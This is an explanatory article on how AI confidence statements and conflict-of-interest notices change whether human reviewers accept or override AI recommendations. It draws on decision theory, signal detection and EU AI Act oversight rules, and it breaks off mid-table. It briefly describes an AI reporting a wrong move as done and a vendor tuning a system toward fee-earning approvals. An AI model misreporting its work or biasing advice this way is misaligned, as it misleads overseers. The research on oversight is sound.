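# How AI disclosures of uncertainty and conflicts of interest affect human deference and override

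## What is disclosed, and how deference and override are measured

Many organisations use AI systems that recommend a decision but leave the final decision to a person, such as a doctor, a recruiter or a bank employee. People defer to the system when they accept its recommendation instead of acting on their own judgement. They override it when they reject or change an output that would otherwise stand. Some systems display how certain an answer is, and some carry a notice that the company behind them gains from a particular choice. Psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers study whether such statements help people catch the system's mistakes or only make them accept its advice more or less often.

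Suppose a loan officer is reviewing a personal loan application. The bank's AI system recommends approval with 85% confidence. Small print below the recommendation states that the software vendor earns a fee on every loan the bank approves. The officer can sign or refuse.

An uncertainty disclosure is a statement by the AI, in words, numbers or highlighting, of how likely its output is to be wrong. A conflict disclosure is a statement that the AI, its operator or a sponsor gains if the user makes a particular choice. Some experiments also use an intent disclosure, which reveals what the AI has been instructed to make the user do or believe ("this assistant has instructions to encourage borrowing").

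The percentage and the fee give the officer different reasons for doubt. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that work on AI still cites, quotes two definitions of trust from the sociologist Bernard Barber. The first is the expectation that the other party is technically competent, and the second is the expectation that it will put one's interests above its own. The 85% is relevant to the system's competence, and the fee is relevant to its loyalty. A system can predict repayment very well and still lean toward approvals because its maker earns money from them.

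### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, specifically the belief-based feeling that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow, so trust and reliance can differ. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. The loan officer may resent the fee but sign anyway because forty more files are waiting.

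How much people say they trust an AI can differ widely from how much they rely on it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but used the AI more, because it was available at any hour and they could ask questions without being judged. Eight interviews are only an illustration, but larger samples also show a loose link between trust and behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with how often they followed the AI's advice at r = 0.425, which leaves over 80% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. A survey in which a disclosure lowers trust therefore doesn't show whether anyone decided differently. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance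 to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance strictly as behaviour.

### Right or wrong, accepted or overridden

To judge deference and override, we need to know whether the AI was right in each case and whether the person accepted its output. Say the officer handles 100 applications, and the AI's recommendation is right on 80 and wrong on 20.

| | Officer accepts | Officer overrides |
|---|---|---|
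| AI right (80 cases) | 72: appropriate reliance | 8: under-reliance |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 14: over-reliance | 6: appropriate reliance |

The officer accepts 86 recommendations and makes 78 right decisions, 72 by accepting right recommendations and 6 by overriding wrong ones. Overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision here because there are only two options. Accepting every recommendation would have given the bank 80 right decisions.

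People relied on automation too much or too little before AI. Lee and See recount how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Now add a disclosure to the officer's screen, and let acceptance fall from 86 to 70. That one figure is compatible with opposite results:

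| | Accepted | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Right ones overridden (of 80) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 86 | 14 | 8 | 78 |
| Officer grows warier of everything | 70 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Officer gets better at spotting errors | 70 | 4 | 14 | 82 |

The warier officer accepts 4 fewer bad recommendations than before but rejects 12 more good ones. Measuring only reliance on bad advice would make this look like an improvement, but the bank is worse off if both kinds of error cost the same. It might be better off if accepting a bad recommendation costs more than three times as much as rejecting a good one.

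The officer who spots errors gets 82 right, more than the system alone. If this officer would get 75 right unaided, the pair has achieved complementarity, meaning the person is right on enough of the cases the AI gets wrong that the two together do better than either alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) ranks this as the most demanding aim of human oversight, above catching errors and taking over when the system fails. Complementarity requires detection ability, which is skill at telling bad outputs from good ones. General wariness only changes the decision threshold, the amount of suspicion a reviewer needs before rejecting an output.

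*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a result close to the middle row. In the experiment, 400 people answered hard logic questions from the US law school admission test, first alone and then again after advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers arranged for the advice to be wrong half the time, and some participants saw its least certain words in red or pink. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, highlighting reduced the share who followed bad advice from 56% to 38%. The share who followed good advice was also lower with highlighting, at 52% compared with 66%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Final accuracy did not differ.

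Higher acceptance can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the results were split by whether the advice was correct, there was no sign that people had become better at telling good advice from bad. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept its advice more often will raise a pooled score, so results need to be reported separately for correct and incorrect advice.

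These measures all require knowing which outputs were right. Experimenters know because they choose the questions, but a bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. To get around this problem, auditors can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real items and measure how often reviewers catch them.

### The usual measures

Few experiments report the whole table. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance in some form, and even those used a mix of measures.

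The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the AI's, which eight of the 22 studies reported. It also counts cases where the person did not defer, such as a loan officer who would have approved the loan without the AI's advice. To avoid this problem, researchers ask for an answer before they show the advice and then count how often people switch to it. This switching rate, which eight studies reported, measures the AI's influence but not whether switching was a good idea. It is also uninformative when the person and the AI start with the same answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states as a rule that reliance cannot be inferred from those cases. Bo and colleagues dropped them, which left 87.1% of their logic answers.

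Two newer measures combine the person's first answer with correctness. Among cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Among cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer. These measures narrow the meaning of over-reliance. An officer who would have made the same mistake unaided and accepts it from the AI is over-reliant in the two-by-two table, but neither measure counts that case. Percentages from studies that use different definitions cannot be compared directly.

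For numerical judgements the standard measure is the weight on advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advised estimate − first estimate)

If the officer puts the chance of default at 10%, the AI puts it at 20%, and the officer settles on 14%, the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. The formula can give extreme values when the first estimate is already close to the advice. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, which included guessing the number of beans in a jar, one participant changed an answer from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544 and scored −69.3. The researchers discarded such outliers. They also showed that measured reliance depends heavily on the cut-off. People relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials if any movement toward it counts as reliance, but in 32.7% of the same trials if only near-total adoption counts.

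Accuracy of the final decision, which 16 of the 22 studies reported, is ultimately what matters to the bank, but it shows little about how people reached that decision. On the logic questions, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 46.1% with advice. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always sided with whichever was right, their own answer or the AI's, so they missed much of the possible gain. Accuracy also depends on how often the AI errs. Distrusting all of a system's advice lowers accuracy when the system is mostly right and raises it when the system is mostly wrong, so results from experiments that fix the error rate at half need careful interpretation.

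Two features of this research limit how far its results generalize. First, 20 of the 22 studies ask participants for their own answer before showing them the recommendation. Bo and colleagues point out that this step makes people think harder than they would if the recommendation simply appeared, as it does on the loan officer's screen. Second, 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople. Reliance on chatbots is also harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user who is persuaded by a model's argument but rejects its recommendation, and the usual measures can't determine whether that user relied on the model. They suggest tracking how advice shapes a conversation turn by turn and whether people check sources.

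### Calibration

A system's stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the system's actual accuracy. Of the answers a system gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a machine's actual abilities. A system whose confidence is perfectly calibrated may still have users who trust it far too much.

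Calibrated confidence scores do not necessarily help a reviewer decide which outputs to override. If a lending system is right on 80 of 100 cases and reports 80% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but the officer cannot tell which 20 are wrong. If it instead reports 90% on 60 applications and 65% on the other 40, with 6 errors in the first group and 14 in the second, it is still calibrated, but 70% of the errors are now in 40% of the files. Confidence scores need to vary in this way to help reviewers sort good outputs from bad. Disclosing the vendor's fee shows the officer which way the advice may lean, but not how often it does.

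### Approving and vetoing

What counts as an override depends on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. In an approval role, nothing happens until the reviewer consents, so a bank pays out no loan before the officer signs. In a veto role, the AI's choice takes effect unless the reviewer stops it, so the loan goes out if the officer stays silent until the deadline. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the approver a gate and the vetoer a switch. These roles are adjacent on an influential scale of automation levels. At level 5 the computer acts "if the human approves", and at level 6 it allows "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Baum and Laux argue that the roles differ in kind, because the approver is a necessary cause of every outcome and the vetoer only of the ones they change. In their account, a sign-off is still a gate no matter how routine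 it has become.

Identical logs can therefore reflect different levels of review. With a veto system, a loan that went through may have had the officer's careful attention or none. With an approval system, someone at least clicked, but a high approval rate does not show that anyone read the file. Some organisations use a third arrangement, in which the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's, much as in the two-stage experiments.

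### Automation bias and Article 14

Psychologists call the tendency to over-rely on automated output automation bias, as distinct from over-reliance in a single case. Aviation researchers documented it long before modern AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias, the only psychological bias in the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the article is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

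Article 14 covers high-risk systems. According to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, these include AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness, so the loan officer's case falls within it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse the output", stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. A confidence figure could help with several of these, but nothing in the list concerns a provider's financial interest in the outcome.

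The article does not yet apply. High-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 available on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery or medical devices. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

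Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch between who bears the duty and where the bias arises. Article 14 requires the provider, here the software vendor, to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises at the bank, where workload and training strongly affect it. They also doubt that regulators could easily enforce the requirement. Proving that automation bias distorted a decision requires establishing what the right decision would have been, which is impossible for many of the decisions the Act covers.

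## What a disclosure should change if the reviewer reasons well

A law can require providers to tell reviewers about a system's limits, but how a reviewer should respond depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Using a rule from decision theory, we can work out which decisions a careful reviewer would change after a disclosure and compare them with what people do in experiments.

### When to reject

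Rejecting a correct output has a cost, c_r. In the loan example, the bank loses a good customer. Accepting a wrong output has a cost too, c_m, because the bank lends money it never gets back. If p is the probability that the output is wrong, accepting costs p × c_m on average and rejecting costs (1 − p) × c_r. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

p > c_r ÷ (c_r + c_m)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the reviewer should reject only outputs that are more likely wrong than right. If a missed error is three times as bad as a needless rejection, the threshold is 25%. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 2%, so the reviewer should reject even an output that is 97% likely to be right. The loan officer's screen shows 85% confidence. Taken at face value, that means a 15% chance of error, and the officer should sign unless a bad loan costs the bank more than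 about 5.7 times as much as a lost good one.

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* summarises the work of Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. A person's threshold also shows how they weigh the two possible errors. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below that, is treating a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Two reviewers who see the same confidence figure can therefore reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake. Designers make the same value judgment when they automate a decision. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to whether a donated kidney should stay in the standard allocation sequence.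 As the cost ratio rises from 0.1 to 9, the probability needed to keep the kidney in sequence falls from 91% to 10%.

An uncertainty disclosure changes p but not the costs, so it should change a decision only when it moves p across the threshold. With equal costs, an officer who learns that the system's confidence is 75% instead of 85% should still accept its recommendation. People may have taken a confidence figure into account even if most of their decisions stay the same.

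The same confidence can also warrant more or less checking, depending on what the AI recommends. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether a stretch of the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They assigned a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert check. If the expert never errs, a check is worthwhile when the risk of error exceeds 1% on a day the model predicts is safe, or 33% on a day it predicts is too warm. A lender that loses far more on a bad loan than on a refused good one should likewise check an approval more carefully than a refusal when the AI is 85% confident in each.

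When a reviewer's threshold is low, the confidence figure has to be very accurate. A reviewer with a 2% threshold has to distinguish outputs that are 97% safe from outputs that are 99% safe, and there are few errors in that range to calibrate against. Yu and colleagues trained a separate estimator of the model's errors, which ranked risky days slightly better than the model's own confidence did. Decisions based on the estimator still had a higher daily loss (0.567 against 0.416), which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating risks near 1% from 1,195 examples.

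Reviewers also take time and make mistakes, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for both. If an error costs L, a check costs c and the reviewer leaves a fraction r of outputs wrong, checking is worthwhile only when the AI's probability of being right is below 1 − r − c/L. If an error costs 100, a check costs 2 and the reviewer leaves 5% of outputs wrong, the cutoff is 93%, so sending that reviewer a 95% confident output does more harm than good.

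The organisation bears all these costs, and the reviewer's own may differ. In the *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) model, a worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever their own confidence is below the AI's accuracy. If employers penalise visible reliance on AI, the cutoff drops. With an 80% accurate AI and a penalty equivalent to ten percentage points of accuracy, the cutoff is 70%, so a worker who is 75% sure keeps their own answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right.

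### What a warning flag is worth

Suppose an AI chooses between two possible answers in each of 100 cases, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The system flags 20 cases as uncertain. The AI is right on 12 of those and on 78 of the other 80. Because it is more likely right than wrong even on flagged cases, a reviewer with no view of their own should accept all 100 answers, and the flag should not change their decisions. The flag becomes useful when it marks the cases where the reviewer's own judgement is better than the AI's.

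| What the reviewer does | Right on 80 unflagged | Right on 20 flagged | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Decides flagged cases alone, 75% right | 78 | 15 | 93 |
| Decides flagged cases alone, 60% right | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Decides flagged cases and a tenth of the unflagged ones alone, 75% right | 76.2 | 15 | 91.2 |

A reviewer who is right 75% of the time is much worse than the AI overall, but if they override only on flagged cases, the total correct rises to 93. A reviewer who is right on 60% of the flagged cases adds nothing. This could happen because a blurred scan or an odd loan application may be hard for the person too. Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, handing over a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI on that set. In their river test, the expert accuracy needed to break even was predicted to be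 about 93% and measured at between 90% and 95%, so an expert who was right 90% of the time would have lowered overall accuracy.

The last row shows how a flag can lower accuracy on the cases it doesn't mark. After seeing warnings on some cases, the reviewer becomes less willing to accept the system's answers on the rest, and decides a tenth of the unflagged cases alone. On those eight cases, a reviewer who is right 75% of the time replaces a system that is right 97.5% of the time, and the total falls to about 91. If the reviewer decided one in six unflagged cases alone, the whole gain from the flag would be gone.

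### Detection ability and decision threshold

The flag in that example helped when it made the reviewer more suspicious of particular outputs, and hurt when the suspicion spread to all of them. Signal detection theory, whose modern form was developed in the early 1950s to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates these effects. Wrong outputs look more suspicious than right ones on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer has to choose how suspicious an output must look before treating it as wrong. Detection ability, written d′, is the distance between the groups in standard deviations. The decision threshold, also called the criterion and written c, is where the reviewer sets that level of suspicion.

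Both come from two rates: hits, the share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects, and false alarms, the share of right outputs the reviewer rejects. If z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A reviewer with a lower c rejects more readily. The percentage of correct answers depends on both d′ and c. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people who try to recognise faces they saw earlier. One gets 84% right and the other 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.0. The second person answers "old" more often, and so recognises 98% of the old faces but wrongly accepts half of the new ones.

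The three loan officers of the previous section come out like this:

| Officer | Bad recommendations caught | Good ones overridden | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Warier of everything | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Better at spotting errors | 80% | 17.5% | 1.78 | 0.05 |

The warier officer's c falls by more than half, but d′ does not rise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing human oversight of AI in these terms. It extends the approach from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, where someone must choose a standard of fairness before anybody can count hits and false alarms.

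A notice about the vendor's fee is the same on every file, like a confidence score that is 80% on every loan, so it can only move the threshold, however well the reviewer reasons. A flag on the doubtful cases or a pointer to the payslip that doesn't match can improve detection ability. Gaube and colleagues add that the reviewer must have access to such cues in time and must notice them, which depends on attention, motivation and training.

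Moving the threshold is sometimes the right response, and there is a formula for how far. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, treat a person and a warning system as two detectors looking at the same event. In the notation used here, the reviewer should reject when the evidence in the file is at least β times as likely to turn up with a wrong output as with a right one, where

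β = (1 − p) ÷ p × c_r ÷ c_m

and p is the probability of error before the reviewer looks at the file. With equal costs and an AI that is wrong on 10% of cases, β is 9. After a flag p is 40%, and β drops to 1.5. Without a flag p is 2.5%, and β rises to 39. A reviewer who reasons well therefore needs less evidence to override a flagged output and much more to override an unflagged one. For a reviewer who is right 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's, disagreeing with the AI is evidence of strength 3 (75 ÷ 25). That clears 1.5 but neither 9 nor 39, which is why this reviewer should override flagged cases and nothing else. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time has evidence of exactly 1.5, the break-even in the first table.

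At 50 to 1, the same flag matters for a different reason. Without it, an output that the 75% reviewer agrees with still has a 3.6% chance of being wrong, above the 2% threshold, so the reviewer cannot safely accept anything. With the flag, an unflagged output that the reviewer agrees with has only about a 0.8% chance of being wrong, so the reviewer can accept about 59 cases in 100. When errors are very harmful, most of a flag's value may come from the cases it leaves unmarked.

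Douer and Meyer assume a perfectly rational person who knows exactly how reliable the warning system is. In their two laboratory experiments, people's contribution to the joint decisions closely matched the predictions, except that people with poor detection ability relied too little on a system much better than themselves. Other studies found changes in the threshold alone. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), AI recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required, with no significant change in their detection ability. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), longer accounts of checking made some of the AI reviewers reject more correct work.

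### Advice from a source with a known interest

A conflict disclosure gives the reviewer reason to expect more errors in one direction. Suppose 70 of 100 loan applicants would repay. A neutral system approves 63 of the good applicants and 3 of the bad ones, so about 5% of its approvals are mistakes. A system tilted toward approval approves 68 good applicants and 12 bad ones. Now 15% of approvals are mistakes, but the share of refusals that are correct rises from 79% to 90%. An officer who learns of the tilt should therefore trust approvals less and refusals more, rather than discount everything the system recommends.

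This arithmetic takes the tilt as fixed, but an adviser with an interest can also adjust the advice to how the listener treats it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this situation. A sender who knows the true state sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. The message itself has no direct effect on either one's payoff. In the simplest version, which a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare works through, the state t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to t, and the sender wants t + b, where b is the sender's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the one they wanted.

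Suppose the state is the right size of a loan, with 1 standing for €100,000, and the vendor's fee grows with the loan, so that the vendor always wants it to be €10,000 larger than the bank does (b = 0.1). If the officer believed every figure, the vendor would have a reason to add €10,000 to the true one. If the officer subtracted €10,000 to correct for this, the vendor would add €20,000 instead, so exact figures stop carrying information.

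Some communication survives if the messages are vague enough. Suppose the sender reports only whether the state is below or above some boundary, t₁. On hearing "low" the receiver picks the middle of the lower range, t₁ ÷ 2, and on hearing "high" the middle of the upper range, (1 + t₁) ÷ 2. The arrangement holds only if a sender at the boundary has no preference between the two messages, so the action that sender wants, t₁ + b, must lie halfway between the two actions on offer. Solving for the boundary gives

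t₁ = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the boundary between "low" and "high" is 0.3, or €30,000. The officer lends €15,000 on "low" and €65,000 on "high". When the right loan is exactly €30,000, the vendor would like €40,000. Both amounts are €25,000 away from that, so the vendor gains nothing by lying.

At a bias of 0.1, at most two messages are possible, because three would need a bias below 1/12 (about 0.083). At a bias of 0.25 or more, no information gets through. Below that, advice from a biased source can still be quite useful. At 0.1, the two vague messages cut the receiver's expected squared error by 63% compared with no advice, and at 0.2 they cut it by 27%.

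"Low" narrows the right loan to a range of €30,000, while "high" narrows it only to a range of €70,000. A reviewer who has read a conflict disclosure should therefore give more weight to advice against the sender's interest, here "low", because it is more precise.

A reviewer who can only accept or override is in a position closer to the game of Chung and Harbaugh, in which an expert recommends one of two actions and the decision maker can also take neither. For example, a salesperson may recommend one of two products to a customer who is free to buy nothing. In their model, a customer who knows that one product earns the salesperson a higher commission partly discounts a recommendation for it and is more likely to buy nothing. Behaviour in their experiment largely followed these predictions.

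The Crawford and Sobel result assumes that both sides know the bias exactly and that the receiver discounts correctly for it. An officer who reads a notice of the vendor's fee still doesn't know the size of the bias, and the experiments with human advisers show that people tend to discount too little even when they do know it. The model also assumes that the sender adapts. If a vendor builds a constant €10,000 bias into its system and never retunes it, an officer who knows the figure can subtract it and lose nothing. The model becomes relevant when the vendor watches how officers respond and adjusts the system to earn more fees.

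Economists who relaxed the first assumption found that disclosure can do harm even when everyone is rational. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared requiring experts to reveal their bias with letting them keep it private. In many cases, both the expert and the decision maker did better without mandatory disclosure, because hiding the bias allowed the more biased experts to communicate more precisely. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers an expert who may have no information and stays silent. A decision maker who knows the expert leans upward suspects that the silence conceals bad news, and chooses too low an action when the expert had nothing to report. In this model, disclosure hurts the decision maker when the bias is small. Similarly, when a fee-earning system returns no recommendation on a file because data are missing, a loan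 officer might think it is hiding a refusal.

### Weighing the AI's judgement or adopting it

Philosophers who study expertise disagree about whether a reviewer should weigh evidence at all when the AI is the better judge. Linda Zagzebski has defended the view that a human expert's judgement should replace one's own reasons, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the version for machines AI preemptionism. The argument is that if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own reasons with its verdict only lowers the accuracy of the result toward your own. In the unflagged cases above, for example, a reviewer who is 75% accurate and overrode every output they disagreed with would lower accuracy from 97.5% to 75%.

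Lange defends a total evidence view, on which the AI's output is one reason to add to the others the user holds. This view needn't lead to more overriding. For a reviewer who weighs the evidence properly, disagreement worth 3 falls short of the 39 needed to override, so the reviewer accepts the unflagged output just as a preemptionist would. The two views give different results when the reviewer has evidence the AI lacked. Suppose the loan officer learns that the applicant's employer is about to close. If such news is 100 times as common among wrong approvals as among right ones, it exceeds the required 39, and the approval is now about 72% likely to be wrong. The officer should then override on the total evidence view, whereas strict preemption requires setting the news aside.

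If a reviewer weights evidence correctly, adding more cannot lower their expected accuracy, so preemption (adopting the AI's answer in place of one's own judgment) can at best tie with weighing both. The best argument for preemption is that people don't weight evidence correctly. Someone who overrates their own hunches may well do better by adopting the AI's answer every time, as the accuracy lost by discarding good unflagged advice suggests. Whether to weigh the AI's answer or simply adopt it therefore depends partly on how badly people weigh evidence.

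Lange's objections to preemption are mostly about what happens when the AI is unreliable. Users may assume that a system with a strong record has already considered everything they know. Lange argues that AI systems also lack the markers of failure that human experts show, such as hesitation and self-contradiction, which give listeners a chance to notice trouble. A user who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained verdict is left with no reasons. A calibrated uncertainty disclosure supplies one of the missing markers. A conflict disclosure undercuts Lange's concession to defenders of preemption that AI systems may be freer than human experts from economic pressure.

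In Lange's worked-out version, the user defers by default but withholds or revisits that deference on any of four grounds: the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons the AI plausibly did not consider. A vendor's fee is weak evidence for the second ground because it shows a motive for bias, not bias itself. As stated, the scheme gives the grounds no weights, so it leaves open how much bias or how good a reason is enough. The rejection threshold can fill that gap when someone can estimate the probabilities. The fourth ground also requires someone to read files on which the AI is nearly always right, because an officer who reads only the recommendation will never learn about the employer's closure.

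## Experiments in which the AI says how sure it is

Researchers have run several experiments to find out whether people treat an AI system's expressions of doubt as a warning.

### Doubt in words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 crowdworkers eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Participants could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from responses by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, while a comparison group saw no AI answers. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four. Some participants saw only plain answers. For others, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems like").

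| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, agreement with it fell by 6 points and accuracy rose by 9, both statistically significant changes. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects in the same directions, but they were not statistically significant. People with no AI did at least as well as any other group. About 93% of them reported searching the web, compared with 19% of those who saw AI answers with no expression of doubt. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without it were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw its answers with no expression of doubt.

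First-person doubt also made people less keen to use the system (2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale), which gives companies a commercial reason to leave it out. Most participants who saw the doubt (102 of 186) understood it as intended, to mean that the system had been unable to answer that particular question well. A few suspected it was there to make the system seem human or to avoid liability.

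The gain in accuracy could mean that doubt helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, or that it made them accept less from an AI that was wrong half the time. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. In an exploratory analysis, they estimated separately how people did when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Applying the formulas for detection ability (d′) and decision threshold (c) to those estimates gives:

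| Answers | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain group, all answers | 33.0% | 11.5% | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| First-person group, without a hedge | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| First-person group, with a hedge | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.29 | 0.59 |
| Impersonal group, without a hedge | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| Impersonal group, with a hedge | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.91 | 0.50 |

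Within each group, a hedge lowered the threshold. It did not improve detection, and could not have, because hedges were placed at random. But the first-person group was better at detection than the group that saw plain answers, even on answers without a hedge. Perhaps seeing doubt now and then made them check more of what the AI told them. They reported reading the linked sources and searching the web more often than the plain group did, although neither difference was significant. With about 100 people in each group, chance could also explain some of the gap in detection.

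If the hedges did work as a general reminder to check, they could also lower accuracy by making people wary of an AI that is nearly always right, as in the earlier example of flagged cases. Participants in this experiment could also look up any answer they doubted.

### Confidence labels that fit or mislead

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied what people do when an AI's confidence is misplaced. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw scripted advice labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on 10 puzzles (50%), while people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided.

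On eight puzzles the AI gave right advice with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence, so the label fitted the advice. On seven the label was misleading, and on the other five the AI expressed medium confidence. The researchers call the fitting labels "calibrated" and the misleading ones "miscalibrated", although calibration normally describes a series of answers, not a single one. Over the whole session, the high and low labels were nearly useless as a guide because they misled almost as often as they fitted, and nobody told the participants this.

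People followed the labels anyway. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. The researchers also compared, as odds ratios, how often people took the worse of two courses:

| Situation | Worse course | Ratio, high confidence | Ratio, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right, advice wrong | Switching to a wrong answer | 0.46 | 0.14 |
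| Person wrong, advice right | Staying with a wrong answer | 0.53 | 5.96 |

A ratio above 1 means that people took the worse course more often than the better one. High confidence made people more likely to abandon a right answer for bad advice, though most still kept it. Low confidence did more harm. People who started with a wrong answer usually rejected right advice labeled low-confidence, but usually accepted it when it was labeled high-confidence. A system that understates its confidence can therefore lead people to reject much of its good advice.

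All participants solved the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the gap between fitting and misleading labels may come from differences between the puzzles. Participants rated advice with fitting labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), and the researchers suggest that people sensed when the confidence was wrong. Ratings differed much more between high and low confidence (2.48 against 1.87), which suggests people mostly valued advice that sounded sure.

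An AI's confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Kim and colleagues found that people were less confident in their final answers on questions where the AI had hedged.

### Does doubt help people tell right from wrong?

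In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) varied which of an AI's answers carried a hedge. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, tries to pick it from a set of 24. The person cannot see which piece the AI has picked. If the instruction is "place the pink spiral piece" and two pieces match, the AI may choose the wrong one and still report that it has placed the piece. In the recordings the researchers chose, the AI had picked correctly about 36% of the time.

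The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people, who took the describer's role and chose whether to accept each move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each person saw one version of the AI's messages. For one version, the researchers used the answer key to add a hedge to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For another, they added the same hedge whenever the model's own uncertainty passed a set level, which a real system could do.

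| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
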